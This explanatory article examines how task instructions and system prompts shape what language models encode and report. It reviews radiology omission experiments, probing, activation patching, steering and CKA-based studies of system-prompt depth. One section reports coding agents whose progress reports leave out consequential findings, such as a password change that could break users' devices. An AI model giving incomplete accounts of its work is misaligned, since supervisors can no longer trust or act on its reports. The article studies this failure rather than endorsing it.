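# How task instructions control what a language model attends to and reports

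## What does it mean for an instruction to control what a model attends to and reports?

A task instruction is the part of a prompt that tells a language model what to do with the rest of its input, such as translate a letter or find a bug in a program. The input usually also contains information the instruction doesn't ask about. The letter may include a threat, or the program may have a security hole unrelated to the bug. Whether these off-task signals appear in the model's answer depends largely on how the developer or user words the instruction. "Gating" here means any process by which an instruction changes which information a model encodes, passes on or puts into words.

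*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested models on 64 radiology texts built from templates. Each text paired a lung nodule (a small round growth) with one dangerous finding, such as a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air collapses a lung. A narrow instruction asked for "a detailed work-up of the nodule", a stricter one told the model to mention nothing else, and an open one asked for all clinically significant findings. Given the narrow instruction, a model may describe the nodule competently but leave out a collapsed lung that it would report under the open one. Depending on the model and the instruction, models omitted the dangerous finding anywhere from rarely to always.

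The model can report the collapsed lung from the same text under the open instruction, so a lack of medical knowledge does not explain the omission under the narrow instruction. Shin counts an omission only where the model mentioned the finding under the open instruction.

The model arguably did nothing wrong, since it was asked about a nodule and answered about a nodule. But the same answer could result from different processes inside the model. The narrow instruction may have kept the model from registering the collapsed lung, or the model may have registered it and left it out of the answer. A tool that reads the model's internal state could recover the finding only in the second case.

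### How a transformer reads a prompt

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position, the model keeps a long list of numbers, a vector called the residual stream. A stack of layers, often several dozen, reads from this vector and adds to it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study from Anthropic, describes the residual stream as a shared memory. At the first layer, the vector holds little more than the identity of the token. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and it picks the next token from those scores. Internal vectors like these are called activations.

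The next token depends directly on the final vector at one position only, the latest one. For the collapsed lung to appear in the answer, information about it has to travel from its own position to the position where the model is writing. Attention heads do the carrying. (The other main component of a layer, the MLP block, transforms the vector at each position separately.) A head computes three smaller vectors from the residual stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the key at each earlier one to get a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted sum of the values:

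output at position i = Σⱼ softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) vⱼ

Here d is the number of entries in each key vector, and softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. The layer adds the outputs of all its heads to the residual stream.

A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how an instruction could act through this formula. Suppose one head at the answering position attends to three earlier positions: "nodule", "collapsed lung" and a filler word. Under the open instruction, let the scores be 1, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 2.72, 2.72 and 1, which give weights of about 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. The narrow instruction feeds into the query and changes it, so that the scores become 3, 0 and 0 and the weights about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. The collapsed-lung vector is unchanged at its own position, but its weight in the head's output has dropped roughly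 ninefold, from 0.42 to 0.045.

Real models have many heads in every layer, so one head may carry information that another gives little weight. The toy model therefore shows a possible mechanism rather than a measured one. "Attention" here means a weighted average and does not imply awareness.

### What the order of the prompt allows

In the models relevant here, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, a restriction called causal masking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which the model adds minus infinity to the score of every later position before the softmax, which sets its weight to zero. Because of this, the keys and values of earlier tokens never change as the text grows, so software can store and reuse them.

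So if the radiology text comes first and the instruction last, the activations at "collapsed lung" are identical under both instructions. A hospital could process the text once, store the result and attach either instruction afterwards. Any gating would have to happen after the text, in the instruction's own tokens or in the answer. If the instruction comes first, the activations at "collapsed lung" can differ, though not necessarily in a way that matters. A system prompt, the text a developer places before the user's message, normally comes first. The model reads it and the message as one stream of tokens, so the system prompt can in principle affect how the model encodes everything that follows.

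In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) measured how the order of image and question affects a model that reads both images and text. They compared the vectors at the image positions with those from the image shown alone, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. With the question after the image, the average similarity was 0.91. The small shift came from the system prompt, since image positions cannot attend to text that comes after them. With the question first, the average fell to 0.86, and to 0.62 in the most affected patches of the image.

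Causal masking can also substantially reduce accuracy, as *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) found with multiple-choice reading tests. Across 21 causally masked models, accuracy was 14.7 percentage points lower on average when the passage came after the question and answer options instead of before them. In that order, the model encodes the options before it processes any of the passage. The last position can still attend to everything, but it has to match the passage to the options in one step, using option vectors that contain no information about the passage. Accuracy with the passage last was close to accuracy with the passage deleted. Encoder models, which have no causal mask, showed a gap of 0.02 points between the two orders.

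### Where the collapsed lung could get lost

Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, point out that a behavioural test cannot distinguish between two failures: the model may never form the relevant information while reading the input, or it may form the information but not express it. The second failure can happen in two ways, because the information may not reach the position where the model answers, or it may reach that position but be outweighed by other information. The failure can therefore lie in encoding, transfer or wording. Researchers usually tell these apart with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a given piece of information from a model's activations.

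A loss at encoding would be detectable at the finding's tokens. When the instruction comes first, a probe on those tokens would detect the collapsed lung under the open instruction but miss it or detect it less reliably under the narrow one. Causal masking rules out this explanation when the instruction comes last.

If the loss is in transfer, the probe should succeed at the finding's own tokens and fail where the model writes its answer. Something like this happens when models count letters. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), probes on Qwen2.5-3B recovered character information with over 90% accuracy from individual tokens in the early layers and over 80% from the word's last token. Accuracy stayed below 80% at the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts its answer. The information was present in the word's tokens whether or not the model answered correctly.

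A loss in wording occurs when a probe finds the collapsed lung at the answering position but the model writes something else. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) traces an example in which models miscount repeated words. The correct count is readable from the first layer onwards, until an MLP block about 85 to 93% of the way through the network overwrites it with a fixed wrong answer. In other cases, the right answer remains but a competing answer scores higher. Ruscio (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, studied wrong answers to factual questions where the right answer was still decodable, and measured how far the right answer's score trailed the strongest rival's. Raising the right answer's support to the level typical of successful answers made its first token the top-ranked one in most failures for most of the models, but most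 of the full answers were still wrong.

These cases show that such losses happen in transformers, but none involves a narrow instruction, so they don't show that such losses explain the missing lung. A radiology answer is also many tokens long, and the model can attend to the text again as it generates each one, so a finding absent from the first answer position may still appear three sentences later. A single probe at the end of the prompt could mislead in either direction.

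### Encoded, used, reportable, reported

The terms "encoded", "used", "reportable" and "reported" are easy to confuse. Information is encoded if a probe can recover it from activations, and used if changing it changes what the model does. It is reportable if the model holds it in a form it can put into words when asked, and reported if it appears in the answer. In the running example, the model's response to the open instruction shows that the collapsed lung is reportable under that instruction, but not whether it stays reportable during the narrow task.

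A model can encode information without being able to report it. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered the activations at one of nine sentences and asked the model which one it was. Early in the training of a 32-billion-parameter model, a probe identified the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model itself was right 11.1% of the time, which is chance. Even before any training, when the network's weights were random, the probe was right 37.2% of the time. By the end of its basic training, the model answered correctly 89.6% of the time. The same model scored only 37.7% when the researchers altered the activations a few layers deeper, so a poor report may reflect the test conditions.

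A model can also use information that isn't in a form it can readily put into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word had to be an adjective, and listed the words its activations most disposed it to say. When asked before the passage what word would come next, the model supplied an adjective, but the label "adjective" appeared nowhere in the lists. When asked instead what part of speech would come next, the model again respected the grammar, and this time related labels appeared at three positions in the same passage.

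### The methods and their weaknesses

To train a probe, researchers run many texts through a model, save the activations at a chosen layer and position, and fit a simple classifier to them. Waldis and colleagues treat the probe's accuracy as a lower bound on the information present, since a better probe might find more. The main weakness is that a probe can find information the model never uses. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny transformers on strings of nested brackets. Probes could recover how deeply nested each position was, yet deleting the directions that encoded depth did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random link. Further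 tests suggested that depth did help to steer the attention. Probes can also miss information the model uses. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), which examines image models that count objects, moving some activations between runs changed the model's prediction even though probes could recover little of the count from them.

Activation patching tests causes directly by copying activations from one run into another and checking whether the output changes. Ok and Lee took the vectors for the answer options from prompts with the passage first and inserted them into prompts with the passage last, which raised accuracy by 6.0 points. In the radiology case, one could copy activations from the open run into the narrow run and check whether the output then mentions the collapsed lung. If it does, the patch may have restored the finding, or it may have carried over only the instruction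 to report everything. Repeating the test with activations from an open run on a text with no collapsed lung would help distinguish these explanations.

A patch can also push the model into a state it would never reach by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple geometric example. If a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius r, combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives the patched point (r, r), which lies r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. This difference sometimes has no effect on later layers, but it can also activate a pathway that ordinary inputs never activate, producing the expected answer for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for signs of this in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and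 Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on individual units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, one constrained search method produced such signs in about 30% of its successes on a grammar task. Their check is unreliable when each unit stays within its usual range and only the combination is abnormal, so the low figures are reassuring but not conclusive.

Attention blocking, which Geva and colleagues introduced in 2023, sets chosen attention weights to zero, according to *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025). If the answer changes, information was travelling by that route. Waldis and colleagues use two versions to separate reading from answering. One hides the instruction from all later tokens, and the other hides it only from the tokens of the text under evaluation. The method's weakness is that information can also travel indirectly,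 through other tokens. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026), cutting the direct route from image to final token has almost no effect, because the text tokens in between already contain the relevant information from the image. Similarly, a full stop after "collapsed lung" might still carry the finding to later tokens after a researcher has blocked the words themselves.

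Steering pushes the model in a chosen direction, usually by adding a vector to the residual stream, with a multiplier that sets the strength. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two models. Stronger steering generally brought more side effects, such as less fluent or less relevant text, and no activation-steering method beat their main prompting baseline on the intended behaviour without causing more side effects. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that a vector that works on average may do nothing or even backfire on individual inputs. Steering also provides only weak evidence that a model was suppressing a finding. If a vector gets the model to mention a collapsed lung, the model may have been withholding that finding, or the vector may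 have introduced it. The obvious check is to apply the same vector to a text in which both lungs are fine.

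## How much do models leave out when given a narrow task?

To measure how much a narrow instruction removes from a model's answer, Shin compares two scores for the same model and text:

gap = R(open) − R(task)

Each R is 1 if the answer mentions the dangerous finding and 0 if it doesn't. The average covers only texts where R(open) is 1. If a model mentions the finding for 30 of 100 such texts under a narrow instruction, its gap is 0.70.

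### The radiology texts

Each of the 64 texts combines one of eight nodule descriptions with one of eight dangerous findings. Shin calls the request for a detailed nodule work-up the "focused" instruction and the order to mention nothing else the "strict" instruction. Two language models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether each answer mentioned the dangerous finding. The rates below are the share of answers in which both judges found a mention of it.

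| Model | Focused | Strict | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.09 | 0.00 | about 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.00 | about 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.48 | 0.00 | about 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.00 | about 1.00 |

Under the focused instruction, the two OpenAI models left out more than 90% of the findings they reported when asked openly, and the two Anthropic models left out about half. The larger model in each pair did no better than the smaller one. The 64 texts share templates, so they are not independent cases. Allowing for this, the 95% interval for the share of findings still reported is 0.00 to 0.23 for GPT-4o and 0.33 to 0.73 for Haiku. The difference between the companies' models is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

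The judging also has weaknesses, starting with the fact that both judges were among the models under test. Shin rescored Haiku's answers without Haiku as a judge, and no rate changed by more than 0.05, but describes no matching check for GPT-4o mini. The judges also read only the first 1,500 characters of each answer, and a detailed work-up can be longer. When Shin repeated the focused test three weeks later and had the judges read whole answers, the two OpenAI models mentioned the finding in 19 to 20% of texts, about twice the original rate. The models may have changed between the tests, so reading whole answers may not explain all of the increase. For these two models, a gap of about 0.8 is probably a safer figure than 0.92. They completed the requested work-up in about nine out of ten texts in the same rerun, so the omissions did not come from a general failure to do the task.

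Shin also wrote 36 driving texts that each described a hazard, such as a child entering the road. The focused instruction asked for the status of the vehicle ahead. The four models mentioned the hazard in 58 to 97% of texts under the focused instruction and in 8 to 33% under the strict one. Shin attributes the difference from the radiology results to the driving hazards being more conspicuous than the radiology findings. That's plausible, but the two sets also differ in subject and in how much detail the instruction requests, so the comparison can't show that conspicuousness is the cause.

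### One question is enough

In another test, with 24 of the radiology texts, Shin varied the number of specific questions about the nodule. With no such question, the models always reported the dangerous finding. A single question cut the reporting rate to nearly zero. Haiku's rate then rose from 0.00 with one question to 0.88 with three, while the OpenAI models stayed at zero from one question to three.

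The answers had also become longer, averaging 189 characters with one question, 435 with two and 1,046 with three, compared with 1,770 under the open instruction. Shin concludes that the breadth of what the model sets out to report matters most. A 189-character answer has room for about 30 words, so if it describes the nodule, it has little room for anything else. But length can't be the whole explanation, since the OpenAI models wrote longer answers and still left out the finding.

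### Counting ribs

To test images, Shin made 48 pictures by adding a yellow star or a faint disc to the left or right of 12 chest images. One instruction asked the model to count the pairs of ribs. The other, an open instruction, asked it to describe everything, "including anything unexpected or artificial". While counting ribs, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never mentioned the star, Haiku mentioned it half the time and Sonnet 54% of the time. Under the open instruction, the four models mentioned it in 79 to 96% of pictures. Results for the disc were similar, at zero to 70% during counting and 67 to 96% under the open instruction.

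The open wording practically invites a model to find something artificial, so some of these reports might have been guesses. Shin checked by showing the models 11 of the images with nothing added. Under the open instruction, GPT-4o wrongly reported an object in 36% of them, Sonnet in 18%, GPT-4o mini in 9% and Haiku in none. No model did so while counting ribs. To separate detection from a readiness to say yes, Shin used a standard measure called d′:

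d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, and a d′ of zero means the model can't tell pictures with an object from pictures without one. The values ranged from 1.38 for GPT-4o to 2.32 for Haiku, so the open reports reflect real detection, though GPT-4o's open rate is somewhat inflated.

The image set is small and slightly flawed. An audit after the experiment found two duplicated scenes and two pictures that weren't radiographs, but excluding them did not change the direction of any comparison. A star is also a poor stand-in for disease. In a pilot with unaltered radiographs, one model reported an enlarged heart when asked an open-ended question and omitted it when asked to count ribs, but the judges disagreed too often for Shin to give a rate.

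### Larger models and a second reader

Shin also gave the 24 radiology texts to three flagship models. GPT-5 never mentioned the dangerous finding under either narrow instruction, but its long reasoning often used up the output allowance and left an empty answer, so the focused result rests on only nine texts and the strict result on 21. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned the finding in 0 to 9% of texts, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83 to 96%. Opus 4.8 mentioned it 96% of the time even when the instruction forbade any other finding or safety caveat and said that including one would count as failure. In one answer it described "a critical finding that I can't ethically ignore".

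Shin suggests that developers differ in how much weight they give in training to following instructions versus reporting dangers. This would fit the pattern across companies, but only the developers have the training records needed to check it. The suggestion also doesn't explain why Sonnet and Haiku, from the same developer as Opus, obeyed the strict instruction every time.

Shin gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the original texts and GPT-4o mini's focused answers, and asked it to flag any critical finding missing from the answers. GPT-4o mini alone had reported none of the 24 findings, but the two models together reported all of them. On 24 texts with no dangerous finding, Sonnet raised three false alerts, a specificity of 0.88. None involved an invented acute condition; they concerned matters such as the recommended follow-up for the nodule. The full recovery was partly to be expected, because Sonnet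 in effect received the open instruction, under which it had already reported nearly everything. The result still confirms that users can receive findings that a narrow first answer omits.

Shin queried all seven models in June 2026, and developers have since released stronger ones. The results for GPT-5 and Opus 4.8 differed so much that the June figures are a poor guide to how any particular later model behaves.

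### Is the model only obeying?

One objection is that a model that leaves out the collapsed lung may simply be following its instructions. This objection is strong for the strict instruction. Shin told the models, "do not mention anything else", so a rate of 0.00 mostly measures compliance, and Opus 4.8 got its high score by disobeying. The objection also has some force against the rib-counting test. Nobody told the models not to mention the star, but a yellow star poses no danger to a patient, and a number fully answers a request to count.

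Obedience is a weaker explanation for omissions under the focused instruction. "Provide a detailed work-up of the nodule" doesn't forbid mentioning other findings, and most people would want a radiologist who saw a tension pneumothorax during such a work-up to report it. Sonnet and Haiku mentioned the finding about half the time when given the same instruction, so obedience alone can't explain why GPT-4o mentioned it much less often. The models must differ in how they interpret a narrow request, or in how much weight they give to danger. GPT-4o may have learned to interpret "work up the nodule" as "write only about the nodule", in which case the omission would be a questionable interpretation rather than a failure to process the text.

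Shin replies that instructions produce the same kind of omission in people. In one study that Shin cites, eleven of twelve ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when they were asked whether to rule out melanoma. On this view, following the instruction produces the omission, so it can't count as a rival explanation. The reply is sound about the danger to patients, since an obedient omission can do as much harm as any other. It is less convincing as a claim that models resemble people in this respect. In the classic experiments, researchers afterwards asked the participants whether they had noticed anything unusual, and many said no. Shin didn't ask the models any such question after a narrow answer, so the models only failed to volunteer what they left out.

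### Cues that the model has to infer

Other tests that seem to measure the same failure often measure a different one. *MixRea* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also starts from human inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something visible while attending to something else. Its 2,246 multiple-choice questions are based on short stories. Each story contains a hint, each question adds a hypothetical condition, and each option is a pair of events. In an invented example, a story about a trip to a café mentions that Tom has left his wallet at home, and the question asks what happens if it rains. The right option pairs "they sit indoors" with "Tom's friend pays". A wrong one might pair "they sit indoors" with something unrelated to the wallet.

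Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 21 models, chose the right option 67.9% of the time. Its consistency, the share of stories for which it answered every question correctly, was 42.8%. Consistency is a stricter measure, so it will always be lower. A model with an independent 67.9% chance of answering each question correctly would get three out of three right only 31% of the time, and the stories average 3.34 questions. The gap alone therefore doesn't show unstable reasoning, as Cai and colleagues suggest it does. Models disregarded the hint between 9 and 21% of the time, which is the more relevant figure here.

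Missing Tom's wallet differs from leaving out the collapsed lung because the prompt tells the model to consider "the logical flow of the story", which makes the hint part of the task. The model also has to work out what the hint implies and combine that with the condition in the question, and it can fail at either step. Models did well when Cai and colleagues tested the hints alone. But accuracy also dropped when the researchers stated both pieces of information outright, which suggests that combining them is hard in itself. Unlike Shin's test, MixRea doesn't check on each question whether the model could have reported the hint's meaning if asked, so a wrong answer may reflect a missing inference rather than an omission.

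*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to Shin's design. The researchers gave models an image and a request with a hidden flaw, such as an instruction to put away "the computer" when the desk held several. OpenAI's o3 pointed out the flaw in 31% of cases, but gave the right answer in 83% when asked directly whether there was one. The difference in ability is smaller than these figures suggest, because the direct questions had yes-or-no answers and guessing would succeed about half the time.

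When the researchers in the same study asked GPT-4o to write its reasoning and final answer separately, it identified the flaw 40.9% of the time in the reasoning but only 17.7% of the time in the answer. In many cases, it described the flaw and then left it out of the answer. The open-weight models showed almost no such difference. However, these flaws were in the request itself, so a model may need to resolve them before it can do the task, whereas a collapsed lung doesn't prevent a model from describing a nodule.

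### What agents leave out of their reports

Models also leave things out when nobody has told them to be narrow. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) studied agents that repair software over many steps and report to a user as they go. In one case, an agent discovered that a password change could cause a server error on some users' other devices, but its progress reports didn't convey this. Across 37 tasks, the agents correctly answered 93.6% of questions about their own work. A separate model that read the full record of the work could answer 92.7%, but one that read only the agents' reports could answer 52.0%.

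Any summary loses detail, so some of this gap is harmless. To allow for this, Xu and colleagues had two models pick out the questions that would matter to a supervisor. The gap was still 36 points on the questions both models selected. Two human annotators found that the reports completely omitted about 34 to 42% of the missing information and mentioned a larger part, 55 to 59%, in too little detail to answer the question. Under Shin's yes-or-no scoring, many of these partial mentions would have counted as reported.

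Agents can also leave important information unused. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions in the agents' working environments. In 97.5% of runs on AppWorld, a set of everyday digital tasks, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b saw documentation for a command that would return the solution, but it called the command in only 0.5%. This tests whether a model acts on information rather than whether it reports it, and a model might avoid such a command because using it looks like cheating. On a different set of tasks, carried out in a computer terminal, an agent that had found a planted solution used it 18% of the time with low reasoning effort and 46% with high effort.

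*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 16 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, offer useful suggestions that nobody requested. The best model, GPT-5.5, offered help that drew on an earlier detail of the conversation in 37.2% of cases after the user had signalled that the task was finished. Failing to suggest how to load a car matters much less than failing to report a collapsed lung, so this result is little evidence about how models handle hazards. Models can also include too much. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026) tested whether they keep to the perspectives that a question asks for, and found that they routinely added others. For many models, the share of relevant material was close to or below that of a baseline that covers everything. A general tendency to say too little therefore can't explain Shin's results, which depend on the request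 and the model.

### People who miss the gorilla

In the best-known demonstration of inattentional blindness, about half of the people counting basketball passes didn't notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. For a long time, most researchers concluded that these people hadn't seen the gorilla at all. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker et al., 2025) tested that conclusion in five experiments with more than 25,000 participants.

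In the first experiment, participants judged which arm of a briefly displayed cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line also appeared off to one side. Afterwards, 28.6% said they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then told them about the line and asked which side it had been on. Of those who had denied noticing anything, 63.6% chose the correct side, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In later experiments, people who denied noticing an object could also identify its colour or shape more often than chance, though sometimes only slightly.

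Some participants saw no extra object but still answered the question about whether they had noticed anything. Their answers let Nartker and colleagues estimate how reluctant people were to say yes:

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A positive c means a bias towards "no". In the largest experiment, 71% of people shown an object said yes, as did about 7% of those shown none, which gives c = 0.45. So people often said no when they had some information about the object. Each person contributed only one critical trial, so the results describe groups and don't show that any particular person who denied noticing the object had seen it. Nartker and colleagues tentatively favour the view that some awareness remained, but they accept that the information may have been unconscious.

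Researchers treated a person's "no" as evidence that the information was absent, but a more sensitive question showed that some of it was still there. When a language model's output doesn't mention a collapsed lung, that is weaker evidence that the information is absent than a person's "no", because the output doesn't contain a denial.

### What behaviour alone cannot show

Shin attributes the gap to the instruction's effect on the report rather than to a failure of perception, because the model reports the finding when given the open instruction. But the open answer comes from a separate run, and if the instruction came before the text, the model may have encoded the text differently in that run.

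A follow-up question in the same conversation would be a better test. After the focused answer, a researcher could ask whether both lungs were normal. Under causal masking, this later question can't change the activations already computed for the radiology text, so a correct answer would show that the finding was encoded and still recoverable despite the narrow instruction. Xu and colleagues measured 93.6% in a test of this kind, but their agents were answering about their own work and had no instruction to be narrow.

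Even then, the follow-up question could lead the model to look back at the text and retrieve the finding. A correct reply therefore wouldn't show whether the finding was lost in transfer or in wording while the model was writing about the nodule.

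## How far into the network do system prompts change the activations?

Researchers can run the same user message with and without a system prompt and compare the activations at each layer. This lets them look directly for changes in how the model processed the text, which comparing answers can't show.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, made this comparison in 17 models from eight families, with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. They wrote 20 system prompts, four in each of five categories, and paired each with 100 general queries. The baseline was the same query with no system prompt.

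### Measuring the change

Their main measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA). For one query and one layer, let X be the table of activations without the system prompt, with a row for each token and a column for each entry of the vector. Let Y be the same table with the system prompt in place. After subtracting each column's mean from that column:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA compares how the tokens are arranged relative to one another in the two runs. It equals 1 if the arrangements match and falls towards 0 as they become less similar. Moving, rotating or uniformly enlarging a whole arrangement doesn't change CKA.

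In an invented example, three tokens each have a single number as their activation, and the centred values are −1, 0 and 1. If the system prompt adds 5 to all three, subtracting the mean removes the shift and CKA stays at 1. If it reverses them to 1, 0 and −1, CKA is still 1, because the distances between tokens stay the same. If it swaps only the last two, giving −1, 1 and 0, CKA falls to 0.25.

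Usama and Chang average CKA over the 100 queries and count a layer as changed if the average is below 0.95. Penetration depth is the share of layers that changed:

penetration = (layers with average CKA < 0.95) / (all layers)

To justify the threshold, the paper reports a CKA of 0.997 ± 0.003 between runs with identical prompts. It puts 0.95 about 300 standard deviations below that, but (0.997 − 0.95) / 0.003 is about 16. That is still far outside the noise, so the error doesn't undermine the results. The threshold does affect the penetration figures. Among the 14 models of up to 14 billion parameters, the highest penetration is 54.5% with a threshold of 0.90 and 81.8% with a threshold of 0.99. The ranking of the models hardly changes, so penetration is more useful for comparing models than as an absolute quantity.

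### Which prompts change the most layers

The averages for those 14 models differ widely between categories:

| Category | Example | Penetration |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a grumpy old man who hates technology." | 50.3% |
| Format | "Respond only in bullet points. Never use paragraphs." | 44.5% |
| Domain | "You are a physics professor at MIT." | 26.2% |
| Safety | "Always prioritize user safety." | 7.3% |
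| Minimal | "You are a helpful assistant." | 4.9% |

Usama and Chang suggest that penetration depends on how far the requested style is from the model's usual one. A prompt to answer as a Shakespearean actor in iambic pentameter reached 61.2%, while one to answer as a kindergarten teacher reached 36.2%. The domain prompts also fit this explanation. Like the persona prompts, they give the model an identity, but they don't ask for an unusual style, and their penetration is about half as high. Length doesn't explain the order, since the safety prompts are slightly longer on average than the persona prompts. The small lead of persona over format is harder to interpret, because two of the four persona prompts also dictate a format.

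Penetration varies even more between models than between prompt categories. Overall, it ranges from 3.6% in Qwen-2.5-1.5B (one of 28 layers) to 68.8% in OLMo-2-7B (22 of 32). Size explains only part of this. In the Qwen-2.5 family, penetration rises to 18.8% at 14 billion parameters but only to 20.1% at 72 billion. LLaMA-3.1-70B, which is about as large, reaches 64.2%. In both large models, persona prompts still penetrate much further than safety prompts (81.5% versus 9.1% in LLaMA and 33.0% versus 5.1% in Qwen).

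Small differences between the three largest models and the 14 smaller ones may not be meaningful, because the researchers seem to have calculated the two groups' figures differently. The overall figures for the smaller models all correspond to whole numbers of layers, which suggests that they averaged CKA over all the prompts before counting layers. The figures for the larger models don't, which fits the method described in the text of computing penetration for each prompt and then averaging.

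### Do the changed layers affect the answer?

A change in activations might not affect the output, so Usama and Chang also used activation patching on ten coding queries. They ran each model with a system prompt, took the five layers with the lowest CKA, and replaced their activations with those from the run without a system prompt. They then did the same for the five layers with the highest CKA. They scored each output by the share of its lines that looked like code, and a model passed if patching the low-CKA layers changed the score by over 0.01 more than patching the high-CKA layers. Sixteen of the 17 models passed. In the three largest, the score changed by more than 0.42 for the low-CKA layers and less than 0.03 for the high-CKA layers.

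The score covers only code formatting, so the test can't show that these layers control refusals or anything else a safety prompt is for. The comparison also favours the low-CKA layers. The arrangement of tokens differs most between the two runs at those layers, so patching them probably disturbs the model more. A fairer control would make an equally large change at the other layers.

Models with higher penetration also gave more varied answers across the system prompts. The rank correlation was 0.761, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. Variety is one minus ROUGE-L, a score for how much wording two texts share in the same order. Without the format prompts, the correlation was 0.645, so bullet points and JSON don't account for all of the correlation.

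This correlation is across models, so it doesn't show that a prompt with low penetration has little effect on a given model's answer. Six of the 17 models belong to the Qwen-2.5 family, which makes the evidence weaker than the number of models suggests. The published p-value of 0.009 for the 14 smaller models matches a sample of 11 rather than 14.

### Encoding without restructuring

The main argument of *The System Prompt Illusion* compares CKA with the accuracy of a probe. At each layer of the 14 smaller models, a classifier was trained to identify the category of the system prompt from the difference between the activations with and without that prompt. Its accuracy averaged 97.8% and stayed above 85% at every layer, compared with 21% for guessing, but CKA fell noticeably only at some layers. Usama and Chang call this encoding without restructuring, meaning that every layer carries information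 about the prompt but only some layers have their activations rearranged. They describe safety prompts as the extreme case, "seen" but not deeply "acted upon".

Part of the contrast in the numbers comes from the measures themselves. The probe receives the full difference between the two runs, including any shift common to all tokens, while CKA removes that shift by subtracting the mean. If a system prompt added the same vector to every token's activations, the probe could detect it perfectly, but CKA would stay at exactly 1. The change could still affect the answer a great deal, since steering usually works by adding a fixed vector.

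There is evidence that prompts act partly in this way. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave six models the same texts or images under different task prompts, such as asking for a story's topic or its emotion. They then looked for the simplest transformation that turns the activations under one prompt into those under the other. A plain shift explained the largest share of the change, and applying it at a single layer moved the model's answers substantially towards the second task. More complex transformations, which also stretch and mix dimensions, brought the answers closer still. This shift isn't exactly the one that CKA ignores, because it is averaged over many inputs at the last token, whereas CKA compares tokens within one query. But the result does show that a prompt can influence behaviour without much rearrangement of the activations.

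CKA is also insensitive to small changes. Usama and Chang prove that, for a small change, the leading term in CKA's drop grows with the square of the size of the change. So if a persona prompt lowers CKA to 0.80, a change of the same kind but half as large would lower it only to about 0.95, which is the threshold. Counting layers on either side of that threshold can therefore class the larger change as a change and the smaller one as no change, even though they differ only by a factor of two.

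### Has the probe learned categories or prompts?

The probe's 97.8% accuracy may also overstate what the model encodes. The 1,900 examples paired 100 queries with only 19 system prompts, and Usama and Chang used five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four-fifths of the examples and tests on the rest. They report no test on system prompts that were absent from training. In an ordinary random split, all 19 would appear in both parts, so a probe could learn to recognise each prompt and its category without finding anything that safety prompts have in common. To check this, researchers could sort the prompts into five arbitrary groups, retrain the probe on those groups and see whether accuracy falls.

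Accuracy did fall on unseen prompts in another study. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) told Llama-3.1-8B to be honest or to lie about factual statements. A simple classifier used the way activations changed across layers to distinguish honest answers, successful lies and failed attempts to lie. It was right 90% of the time on new statements and 77% when the system prompts were new as well, compared with 33% for guessing.

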